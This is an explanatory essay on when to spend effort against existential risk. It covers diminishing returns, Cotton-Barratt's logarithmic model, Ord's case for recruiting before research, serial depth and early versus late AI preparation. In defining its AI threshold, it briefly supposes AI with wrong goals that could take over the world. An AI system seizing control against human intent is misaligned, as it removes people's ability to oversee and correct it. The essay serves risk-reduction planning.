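# Diminishing returns and the timing of work to reduce existential risk

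## What decides whether to act now or later

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a technologically mature future that is irreparably bad. He argues that natural hazards pose very little of this risk over a century and that most of it comes from technologies people have not yet built. He reports that people who had looked into the question typically estimated the total risk for the century at 10 to 20 percent, though these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

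People who want to lower these risks have to choose when to work as well as what to work on. A foundation can pay for research this year, or invest its money and pay for more research in five years. Waiting lets savings earn interest, and people usually understand a danger better once it is close. But the danger may arrive first, the foundation may fail, or many other funders may enter the field and take the best opportunities. The philosopher Toby Ord weighed several of these effects in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. In the same year Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which contains the formula used in most later attempts to quantify the choice.

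The marginal value of work or money is the good that one extra unit does, given what others are already doing. It can be tiny even where the total good is enormous. For example, a vaccine may save millions of lives even though the last researcher to join the project made almost no difference. Returns diminish when each extra unit achieves less than the one before it. Direct work is work on the risk itself, such as research on making AI systems safe. Capacity building is work that makes more work possible later, through recruiting, training, fundraising or investing money.

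A discount rate is the yearly rate at which later results count for less. Here it mainly reflects the chance that some catastrophe or upheaval makes the later result useless. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) calls this the catastrophe-rate component. If a fund has a 95 percent chance of surviving the next five years with its purpose intact, the 5 percent chance that it won't amounts by itself to a discount rate of about 1 percent a year.

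### A steady danger and a danger with an unknown date

Asteroids pose nearly the same danger every year. An object about 10 km across wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the chance of a similar impact at about 1 in 100 million per year. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, gives a similar figure of 1 in 1.5 million per century for objects of 10 km or more. The chance is higher, about 1 in 5,000 per century, for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, which Newberry counts as catastrophic but not existential.

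A danger of this kind is a state risk, meaning one that comes with remaining in a certain condition, here a planet's lack of defences, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. Protection that starts earlier covers more years. The page *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the term to Bostrom and concludes that there is some reason to reduce state risks as soon as possible.

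Advanced AI is the usual example of a step risk, also called a transition risk, which arises when the world moves from one state to another. Here, the new state is a world with AI systems powerful enough to take control of it. Working safeguards need to be ready when the transition begins, but finishing them ten years early gives no more protection than finishing them the week before.

Nobody knows when that week will be. AI timelines are probability distributions over the date when AI will transform the world, and they mean little unless the forecaster defines that transformation. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) argues that planners should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and stop debating whether timelines are "short" or "long". Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord's median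 date for it is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from three years to a hundred. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord kept the 2038 median and treated that point as the deadline for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

A short delay to asteroid work loses a small share of its benefit, while the same delay to AI safety work risks losing all of it. Suppose a programme could remove the whole risk from 1-10 km asteroids from the day it begins. Delaying it by five years would forfeit 5 percent of its benefit over a century, leaving people exposed to a 1-in-100,000 chance of an impact during the delay. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI arrives within the same five years, and that a programme could make the transition safe and would take no time to carry out. Delaying that programme by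 five years would have an 80 percent chance of losing nothing and a 20 percent chance of losing the entire benefit.

### Where logarithmic returns come from

The value of an extra unit of work depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows even roughly how hard many of these problems are. Cotton-Barratt contrasts building an economical fusion reactor with giving every child a laptop. The laptops would be expensive, but one could estimate the cost. The reactor's true cost might be ten or a hundred times one's best guess.

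Cotton-Barratt's model gives each problem a difficulty D. Work achieves nothing until it totals D units, at which point the problem is completely solved. Expected progress rises smoothly with work only because we don't know D. As a rough test of deep ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that there should be no number X for which one is more than 30 percent sure that D lies between X and 10X. Someone who passes this test has a probability distribution for D that spans several orders of magnitude and can't have a sharp peak on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces it with a distribution that is flat on that scale between a, the least work that could plausibly suffice, and b, the most that the problem could plausibly need.

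Inside the box every order of magnitude is equally likely. On the logarithmic scale the box is ln(b) − ln(a) wide, which is ln(b/a). By the time people have done x units, they have covered ln(x/a) of that width. The chance of success is the fraction they have covered:

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), for x between a and b.

If a = 10 and b = 100,000, the box spans four orders of magnitude, each with a probability of 25 percent, so it passes the 30 percent test. Its width is ln(10,000), or 9.21. Going from 100 to 200 units therefore adds ln(2)/9.21, or 7.5 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units adds the same 7.5 points for ten times as much work. Returns are called logarithmic when, as here, each doubling of effort adds the same amount.

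Differentiating shows that one more unit at x adds 1/(x × ln(b/a)) to the chance of success, so the marginal value is inversely proportional to the total.

| Total work (units) | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0109 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.00109 |

The marginal value of work depends only weakly on b, the worst case, which is the guess people find hardest to make. Raising b a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 10 million, increases ln(b/a) only from 9.2 to 13.8, which cuts the marginal value by a third. An error of the same size in x, the amount of work that others will do, changes the marginal value a hundredfold. This is why arguments about timing depend more often on how crowded a field will become than on how hard its problems are.

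People can also learn from failure. If they have done z units of work and would have noticed success, they can cut off the part of the box below z, and the chance of success from one more unit becomes 1/(z × ln(b/z)). After 1,000 fruitless units in the example, this chance is 0.0217 percentage points, twice the figure in the table, because half of the box has gone. The table's figure is still right for someone planning today for a later date when the field will have reached 1,000 units, because the problem may well be solved by then. Cotton-Barratt also considers greater ignorance, using a Pareto distribution with no upper limit. The chance is then α/z, where α measures how quickly large difficulties become unlikely, so it is still inversely proportional to the total work done.

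Most fields contain many problems, and in these fields logarithmic returns can describe actual results as well as expected ones. In an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt points out that if resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady pace. New drug approvals in the United States roughly fit this pattern, since they have been about linear in time while spending grew exponentially, though other causes may contribute. The companion essay on theory gives a reason for logarithmic returns. If a field has about as many problems of difficulty near 1,000 as near 100, and the harder ones are no more valuable, then researchers who take the easiest first need ten times as many resources for each new batch of equally useful answers as for the last.

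Cotton-Barratt also tested a less orderly field, in which researchers work on all the problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, marginal returns fell by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, where the logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2. The rule works best when the problems vary widely in difficulty, and with 200 problems, which cover a wider range, the factor was 1.9.

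### When the assumption fails

The box assumes ignorance, so it goes wrong when people know something. Suppose engineers are sure a project will take between 900 and 1,100 units, with every value in that range equally likely. Going from 100 to 200 units adds nothing to the chance of success by that point, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds 50 percentage points. A donor facing such a threshold should ask whether the total will reach it, and whether her own contribution could push the total past it.

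Cotton-Barratt describes two milder cases of partial knowledge. A project may combine a poorly understood part with a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units, so it cannot succeed with fewer than 1,000 in total. Or people may already know a slow, reliable method that takes 100,000 units and be looking for a quicker one. Returns are then roughly logarithmic over a long range, but much of the probability of success is concentrated at 100,000 units. Some problems are also impossible, or would take more work than anyone could do, and for these the box greatly overstates the chance of success.

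Returns may diminish more slowly in new fields than in mature ones. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Quadrupling the total work would halve the marginal value of further work under square-root returns, but cut it to a quarter under logarithmic returns. As Cotton-Barratt says, headcounts are a doubtful measure of progress, but the difference matters for existential risk because several of the fields involved are new.

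At the other extreme, returns on the search for near-Earth asteroids diminish steeply. By August 2025, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km and expected to find about 50 more. Newberry estimates that the search had cost about $600 million by around 2019. It lowered the estimated chance of a 1-10 km impact in the next century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000 without any deflection, because none of the tracked asteroids was on course to hit Earth. Newberry assumes that finishing the search would cost another $1.2 billion. That could remove at most the remaining 1 in 120,000, so twice the money would buy at most about one twenty-third of the reduction. Returns fall more steeply here than they would on a logarithmic curve because there are only so many asteroids to find.

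### Diminishing in the total or diminishing per year

Whether diminishing returns favor starting early depends on which other work makes an extra unit of work less valuable. They can seem to favor it because the easy discoveries are made first, so whoever starts early should get them.

Returns diminish in the total when an extra unit of work is worth less the more work people do by the deadline, no matter when they do it. Research on a single hard question is close to this, because results last once someone has found them. In Cotton-Barratt's models, the x in "one over x" is all the work a problem will receive before people need the solution, including work nobody has started.

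Take the box from 10 to 100,000 again, and suppose others will do 400 units of work before a fixed deadline. When the field has done 10 units, a donor pays for 10 more. This raises the total at the deadline from 400 to 410, so the donor adds ln(410/400)/9.21, or about 0.27 points. Doubling the total from 10 to 20 adds 7.5 points at first, but the others would have done that easy part themselves, and they now start where the work is harder. A donor who pays for 10 units in the final year also adds about 0.27 points.

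Commenters on Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project debated whether diminishing returns favor starting early. One suggested that people who start on AI safety sooner will do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that they take the easiest work and leave less of it for everyone else, so the effects should cancel. The reply is correct if the deadline is known and the amount of later work is fixed, in which case diminishing returns alone give no reason to start early. It no longer holds if early work attracts more workers, which the same commenter acknowledged could happen, or if nobody knows when the deadline is.

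Having the answer sooner can also be valuable. In a December 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and then spending it on research. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same either way, apart from the interest. Spending now raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is all spending so far and k reflects how hard the problem seems. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, spending the dollar now has an expected benefit of kB/z, while waiting earns interest at rate i. A sole funder should therefore keep spending until z reaches kB/i. A k of 1/15 corresponds to roughly even odds of success before the field has done a thousand times as much work as it has so far. With that k and 3 percent interest, the funder reaches that point when total spending is a little over twice B.

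For asteroids, B is a year of protection, and the amount of protection is about the same every year. For AI, having a solution a year sooner helps only if the transition happens during that extra year, so B is the probability that it does, multiplied by the value of being ready.

Returns diminish per year when each extra unit of spending is worth less the more people spend in that year. This fits opportunities that expire. If thirty good applicants want to start in safety research this year, the first grants go to the strongest, and those who aren't funded take other jobs and are unavailable in the next round. It also fits work with serial depth, meaning steps that must be done one after another and can't be sped up by adding staff. Ten people working for one year may make less progress than two people working for five. Where returns diminish per year, money does more in years when others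 spend less, so a donor who expects others to spend heavily later has a reason to give before they do.

Much actual spending, such as a grant to a young researcher, both uses up one of this year's openings and adds to the stock of results.

### A five-year wait, worked both ways

The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a fund can spend its money on direct work now or hold it for five years.

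Invested at 10 percent a year, the money grows by a factor of 1.61 over five years. Better knowledge of what helps makes each dollar 1.5 times as effective. This factor represents what Ord calls nearsightedness, the tendency to know less about what will help when the danger is further off. The fund survives with probability 0.95. The deadline falls within the five years with probability 0.2, in which case unspent money is worth nothing. Other funders spend 20 units a year for the first five years and 60 a year for the next five. For simplicity, an early deadline comes at the end of year five, just before the fund would have spent its money, and a late one comes at the end of year ten.

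In the first case, returns are logarithmic and diminish within each year, so if others triple their spending, an extra unit is worth a third as much. The value of an extra unit spent now is set to 1.

| Effect of waiting five years | Multiply by | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Money grows | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knowledge improves | 1.5 | 2.415 |
| The fund may fail | 0.95 | 2.294 |
| The deadline may come first | 0.8 | 1.835 |
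| Others spend three times as much per year | 1/3 | 0.61 |

Waiting is worth 0.61 times as much as acting now, and the fund should spend.

Now suppose that returns diminish in the total. By an early deadline others have done 5 × 20 = 100 units. By a late one they have done another 5 × 60 = 300, which makes 400. The marginal value of a unit is one over whichever total applies, and the constant ln(b/a) cancels out of the comparison. Work done now counts in both cases:

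0.2 × 1/100 + 0.8 × 1/400 = 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004.

Work done in five years counts only if the deadline is late, but there is 2.294 times as much of it, after allowing for growth, knowledge and the risk of failure:

0.8 × 2.294 × 1/400 = 0.00459.

Dividing 0.00459 by 0.004 gives 1.15. Waiting is now worth 15 percent more than acting, in the same world and with the same fund.

The result reverses because other people's spending grows. If returns diminish with spending per year, that growth counts heavily against waiting. Even if an early deadline were impossible, waiting would be worth only 2.294/3, or 0.76, times as much as acting now. With a one-in-five chance of an early deadline, waiting would be better only if others' spending grew by a factor of less than 1.84. If returns instead diminish with total spending, money spent now and money spent later are added to the same 400 units when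 the deadline is late, so others' growth is no reason to hurry. The reason to act now is that the deadline might be early. That case supplies half the value of acting now, despite its low probability, because an extra unit achieves four times as much in it.

Waiting comes out only slightly ahead. If the chance of an early deadline rises from 20 percent to 25, the ratio drops from 1.15 to 0.98. It also drops below 1 if knowledge improves by a factor of less than about 1.3. Both calculations also assume that the other funders don't respond to what this one does. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption and notes that it could be wrong in either direction, since early money may attract other funders or lead them to put their money elsewhere.

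The assumption of logarithmic returns matters just as much. Cotton-Barratt warns that it does "quite a bit of work" in such models. In the illustration, if the field is young and returns instead follow the square root of spending, tripling yearly spending cuts the marginal value by a factor of 1.73 rather than 3. The per-year answer then rises from 0.61 to 1.06, and the answer for the total rises from 1.15 to 1.53. Waiting is now better on both calculations, but its 6 percent lead on the per-year one is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

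## Research, training or recruitment: which should come first

A community can have some members recruit, train or raise money while others do research, whereas the fund in the last example could buy only direct work, now or later. In 2014 the community working on existential risk was small and expected to continue for decades. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that it should spend more of the next decade building itself up and choosing its direction, and leave more of the research on specific risks to the decades after that.

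### Five effects of timing

Nearsightedness is the only one of the five effects Ord describes that favours later work. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then find that AI was not the biggest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Even if she could not reasonably have foreseen this, she would have wasted less effort by waiting until she knew more.

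Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He doesn't derive the figure, but moderately pessimistic assumptions are enough to reach it. Suppose early research has an even chance each of addressing the right risk, taking the right approach, and being something nobody else would have done. Suppose also that later tools would halve the labour. Early research is then worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6 percent, of well-aimed research near the deadline.

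The other four effects favour starting early. One is course setting, which means checking whether the community is heading in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't. An earlier correction is worth more because it improves all the work that follows. Ord gives the example of a community that trains specialists for one particular risk when it should be training generalists. He counts his own essay as course setting.

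Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. People who study early in their careers have more years to use what they learned. Reducing the chance of collapse is one of the most important improvements an organisation can make.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour faster, because recruits recruit others. Ord expects that a young movement can grow by more than 10 percent a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and he suggests that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But if a movement will spend most of its life at a plateau, he thinks it may be better to treat its growth as a form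 of self-improvement, a one-time improvement that lasts.

The last effect is serial depth. Some research may have to be done in sequence, just as builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. Ord was least certain about this effect. The examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord also thinks it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction in 2014 could produce "ten times as much value". He doesn't specify the baseline. If he means ten times the value of research near the deadline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of specific research that year. Even if both of his figures are too extreme by a factor of five, an hour of recruiting was still worth four hours of research.

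He therefore suggests that career advice might change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to specialist technical work. Nearsightedness is little problem for flexible resources because their owners can redirect them once they know what is needed.

How long each stage should last depends on the deadline. Ord took his deadline from a survey described in full in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040 overall and 2050 among the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

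One group strongly influenced the 2040 date. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The spread was also very wide. The median date was 2022 for a 10 percent chance, only eight years after Ord wrote, and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

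### The haste consideration

Two years before Ord's essay, the 80,000 Hours blog post *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012) made a stronger claim for recruitment. It was about effective altruists, people who dedicate a large part of their lives to doing as much good as they can. Wage guessed that most people, if they went about it strategically, could win over someone at least as effective as themselves in less than two years.

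A woman could do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of her life improving the world. She would do at least as much good by spending those two years recruiting someone equally effective and then giving up altruism permanently, because the recruit would do everything she would have done. On this argument, her next two years may matter more than all the years that follow. The argument assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

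In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik treats the argument as a claim about rates of return. If one altruist becomes two in two years, the return is 41 percent a year. He objects that no movement can keep this up. In his example, wealth grows through 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods, for a total of 884. Skipping the first step, so that everything happens one period sooner, raises the total by 5.5 percent, to 933. Someone who saw only the early periods would think the head start had doubled everything.

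He also applies the argument to the past. If a movement was growing by 50 percent a year in 1975, constant compounding would make a year of work then worth about 190,000 years of work in 2005. Very few activists of the 1970s can have had that much influence.

Tomasik accepts that haste may be justified if advanced AI arrives while the movement is still growing fast. A movement that started two years earlier would then be much larger when the AI arrived, and one that started later would not have had time to catch up.

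The effective altruism movement's growth did slow, from more than 50 percent a year around 2010 to only about 10 percent a year in 2018-2020, according to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post. Its author had seen similar patterns in AI safety. Individual recruiters also run out of easy prospects, because people persuade their best friends first and find everyone else harder. The author's rough advice to students was to spend between a month and a year of full-time effort on recruiting, depending on the person.

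### When recruiting stops winning

How much a plateau matters depends on whether the recruits would have joined later anyway. If so, the recruiter's contribution disappears once the field is full. If they would never have joined, the field stays larger until the deadline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers and 26 years until a known deadline, like Ord's community in 2014 with a deadline of 2040. It grows by 20 percent a year for ten years, because members attract new members, and then levels off at about 620. A year of recruiting brings in half a person, which is roughly Wage's rate. These recruits attract others at the same 20 percent a year while the field is growing, and every newcomer trains for two years before doing research.

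Because of nearsightedness, research loses about 9 percent of its value for each year between it and the deadline. A year of research at the start is therefore worth a tenth as much as a year at the end, as in Ord's estimate. Returns diminish with the total amount of useful research, so an extra unit is worth the same whether a current researcher or a future recruit produces it. The table gives all values in years of research done in the final year.

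| Years left | One year of research | One year of recruiting, if recruits would have joined later anyway | One year of recruiting, if recruits would never have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.10 | 2.26 | 23.5 |
| 19 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 6.2 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.50 |

Half a recruit in the first year becomes 2.6 people by the time growth stops. If none of them would otherwise have joined, they do about 47 years of research before the deadline, worth 23.5 after adjusting for nearsightedness. If all of them would have joined anyway, recruiting adds only about ten years of research, worth 2.26. Recruiting at the start beats research by 235 to 1 in the first case and 23 to 1 in the second. Ord's figures imply a ratio between these, 100 to 1.

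The two cases differ far more in when recruiting should stop. If recruiting brings in people who would not otherwise have joined, it is the best option until four years are left. If it only makes people join sooner, it stops being the best option with 18 years left, because newcomers take two years to train and the field will be full by then. In that case, a community that kept recruiting until the deadline was close would waste more than a decade of effort.

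Wage's recruiting rate may be too optimistic. If it takes ten years of recruiting to bring in one person, recruiting stops being better than research with eight years left in the favourable case and 21 in the unfavourable one. Removing nearsightedness altogether barely changes either switching point. Nearsightedness greatly affects the size of recruiting's advantage at the start, but near the switch a recruit's research comes only a few years after the research the recruiter gave up, so the community's knowledge has had little time to improve.

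### A movement with nothing to show

A movement that only recruits may fail to attract anyone. One commenter on Ord's essay in July 2014 argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had already conceded much of this in the essay, writing that it would be extremely difficult to maintain a movement whose work stayed abstract for a long time, and that early research might give the subject enough academic standing to bring in mainstream scientists.

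In a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik reproduces, Ord went further: he thought an organisation would be much more convincing to recruits if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half", on first-order work. That seems hard to reconcile with a hundred-to-one advantage for growth. The two views are consistent only if the low value he gives to early research counts its findings but not the people those findings attract. A community that took his estimates literally and stopped doing research would soon have trouble recruiting.

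The same commenter also argued that people learn things by trying that they cannot learn by planning. Software developers often build something small, see how it works and then decide what to do next. Ord accepts early research that helps people judge whether a risk is credible or which part of it to work on, and classes it as course setting. The commenter replied that such research also has direct value, because somebody has to do the work eventually and the results last if researchers share them.

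This objection weakens the case for waiting more than Ord allows. People see a danger more clearly as it approaches partly because somebody has been studying it. If everyone puts off research until the danger is better understood, they will have to rely on outsiders to study it. Tomasik, who thinks learning is the best reason for patience, reports that his estimates of how much good various options would do have changed by factors of up to 100. He adds that nobody can fully understand effective activism through armchair reasoning alone.

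Fast growth can also damage a movement. Ord lists three dangers: more noise, a change in core values and a higher risk of collapse. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* page describes how a large influx of people with particular interests could slowly reorient a whole movement towards those interests. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, suggests that movements may do better to build a good reputation before making themselves widely known, especially if public perception could greatly affect the size at which they level off. In the illustration, a reputation that raised the plateau would be worth far more than a recruiting drive that only filled the field sooner.

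Recruits may also fail to follow when the movement changes its mind. The nine-year retrospective complained that members' habits had hardened, and that they objected when leaders moved on to what the leaders saw as higher priorities. A commenter replied with an example. In 2015 someone chooses a year of recruiting over a year of direct work on cause P, because she expects recruiting to produce two years of other people's work. By 2020 she thinks cause Q is ten times as important, but only a quarter of her recruits have moved to Q with her. Their half a year of work on Q is worth five years on P, so recruiting did better than she had expected. If only 5 percent of the recruits had moved, their work alone would still have matched her year of direct work.

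The author accepted that this changed the analysis, but still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because few people recruited for one cause switch to another and recruiters become more fixed in their own views in the process. The disagreement is about whether 25 percent is realistic, and neither side had data on it.

Ord's advice concerns a community's labour as a whole, so individuals need not all follow the same sequence. A gifted AI researcher who is a poor recruiter, for example, should probably do research in any decade.

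### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, puts much more weight on serial depth than Ord did. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if the community gets all 900 of the other person-years in exchange. Soares was criticising researchers who defend work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it also helps alignment.

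His numbers fit Ord's situation, since 2040 was 26 years away in 2014. A community that spent its first decade entirely on growth would have had 16 years left for work that takes 25. But the four long pieces would have occupied only four people. Everyone else could have recruited and trained until the last several years and still finished the other 900 person-years of work on time. Even on these pessimistic numbers, serial depth requires a few researchers to start at once but barely affects what most of the community should do.

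It is hard to know which few lines of inquiry are serial. One reply to Soares points out that people may not be able to identify them until they have the results of work that can be done in parallel. If only one in ten long lines of inquiry succeeds, a community that needs four successes has to start about forty, which would have taken up a large share of the field in 2014.

Other replies question how much of the work is serial. Soares's examples, such as Einstein's general relativity, all come from mathematics and theoretical science. Engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of the note answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once someone does, many engineers could work on it at the same time. Another commenter suggested that rough methods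 might be good enough for AI systems of about human ability, which could then help with the rest.

Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure what share of the work is serial. Soares calls his model simplified and says that 25 years already seems fast for work of this kind. If Ord's figure of a couple of years is closer to the truth, Ord's order stands almost unchanged. A later thread, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, takes Soares's premise as given and is a request for techniques to get round it.

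### The advice after twelve years

Ord's dates have held up well. The 2038 median he gave Wiblin is two years earlier than the survey median he used in 2014, though it is for a higher threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey the date was 2060, so these forecasts can move by more than a decade in a year.

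The expected date has barely changed, so the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. The decade that Ord set aside for course setting, self-improvement and growth is over, and on his schedule specialist work should now take a larger share of the effort. The movement's growth had slowed by 2018-2020, which also supports this shift, at least if most recruits would have joined eventually.

It is harder to tell whether research done in the meantime was worth as little as Ord feared. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later essay on the EA Forum, counts about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. It describes many of the 300 as doing theory with little connection to actual models. This supports Ord's view, since the field was still tiny and much of its research seems to have been misdirected. But it is one observer's impression,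 and faster recruiting might have produced more of the same theory.

Research closer to actual models has critics too. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that a "pragmatic" school of alignment research helped the three leading AI companies push towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety. If so, some direct work did harm, and recruiting more people into it would have done more. The community would then have gained most from course setting, however it divided its effort between research and recruitment.

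Ord soon qualified the advice in a postscript, where he credits Cotton-Barratt with "a major additional reason" for early research, which is that extra work is worth more if the deadline comes early. An early deadline was already a serious possibility in 2014, since the survey's 10 percent date was 2022.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts for the EA Forum, brought Ord's Global Priorities Project essay back to readers' attention and polled them on whether, over the past decade, the community should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. At least eleven people voted, but the thread doesn't include a total or average. The only voter whose figure is given agreed mildly, at 20 percent. That voter thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and had several times drained resources from things that were making it grow.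 Another commenter liked the example of the School for Moral Ambition, which had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones.

The poll is very weak evidence about what the community should have done. The voters were self-selected from people who had joined the movement and stayed, so the poll missed anyone whom a different strategy would have attracted or kept. It also left out course setting and self-improvement, two of the three kinds of work that Ord recommended for the decade. Some voters may have been answering a different question. Clara Torres Latorre, for example, explained that her answer rested largely on her view that people who expect advanced AI soon have more influence on the discussion than their forecasts deserve.

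## Preparing for AI that comes early or AI that comes late

A safety researcher with a free year can use it to prepare for advanced AI that arrives in a few years, or for AI that arrives decades from now. If AI comes soon, Cotton-Barratt suggests working directly on technical problems, such as how to give a machine the right values. Researchers may also have to guess how the first systems will work in order to solve at least some cases in time. If AI comes late, they can look for more general solutions and spend years drawing other people into the field.

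Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that preparing for AI that comes early could be more valuable than preparing for AI that comes late, even though almost everyone then thought a late arrival much more likely. When AI comes early, people have had less time to work on its dangers, so an extra unit of work adds to a smaller total and achieves more. Only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives in 2030, while many others will get the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060.

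### Two models of one extra unit

In Cotton-Barratt's early scenario, S, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015. In the late scenario, L, this happens 20 to 70 years after 2015. He leaves out scenarios with longer waits because current work would probably matter less in them.

The value of an extra unit aimed at one scenario is the probability of that scenario times the chance that the unit solves the problem. Under logarithmic returns, that chance is inversely proportional to all the work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Dividing the value for early AI by the value for late AI gives the direct-value model:

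v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n corrects for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant a unit of work done now is compared with one done just before AI arrives. The last term, r, is the total relevant work everyone will have done by the deadline in that scenario. The late total is in the numerator because a larger total makes an extra unit of work worth less.

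The full version also has a term for how widely the difficulty of each problem might vary, but Cotton-Barratt drops it because that range only weakly affects marginal value.

He also warns that the last term should compare the expected values of 1/r rather than the expected totals. Suppose people are equally likely to have done 10 units or 1,000 by the time early AI arrives. The average total is 505, but the average of 1/r is 0.0505, which is what it would be if the total were known to be about 20. Uncertainty about how much others will do therefore makes an extra unit more valuable, because it may be one of very few.

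The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the opposite extreme, and assumes that work on each problem attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Suppose people have done 100 units so far. One more unit raises the total by 1 percent now and keeps it 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent rise adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total has reached 200 or 20,000. The date of the deadline no longer matters, and the ratio becomes

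v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work people have done on the problem so far. Cotton-Barratt considers the assumptions unrealistic, since growth eventually levels off, and notes that they favour work on late AI.

### What the guesses were worth

The numbers came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Term | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
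| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work for early AI is worth about three times as much as one for late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit for late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as one for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks the true figure is somewhere between the two.

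This is a very small sample from a single institute, and the eight people who guessed the probabilities had discussed them first, so their answers aren't independent. The guesses also vary so much that combining the lowest ones in the direct-value model gives a ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. No one person may have made all the lowest or all the highest guesses, but Cotton-Barratt says that replacing one person's guesses with another's might change a definite preference for early AI to a definite preference for late AI.

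He draws fairly modest conclusions. On the median guesses, neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. Work for late AI does most of its good by attracting more work, so people should plan it with that in mind. The models also weakly support putting more effort into preparing for early AI.

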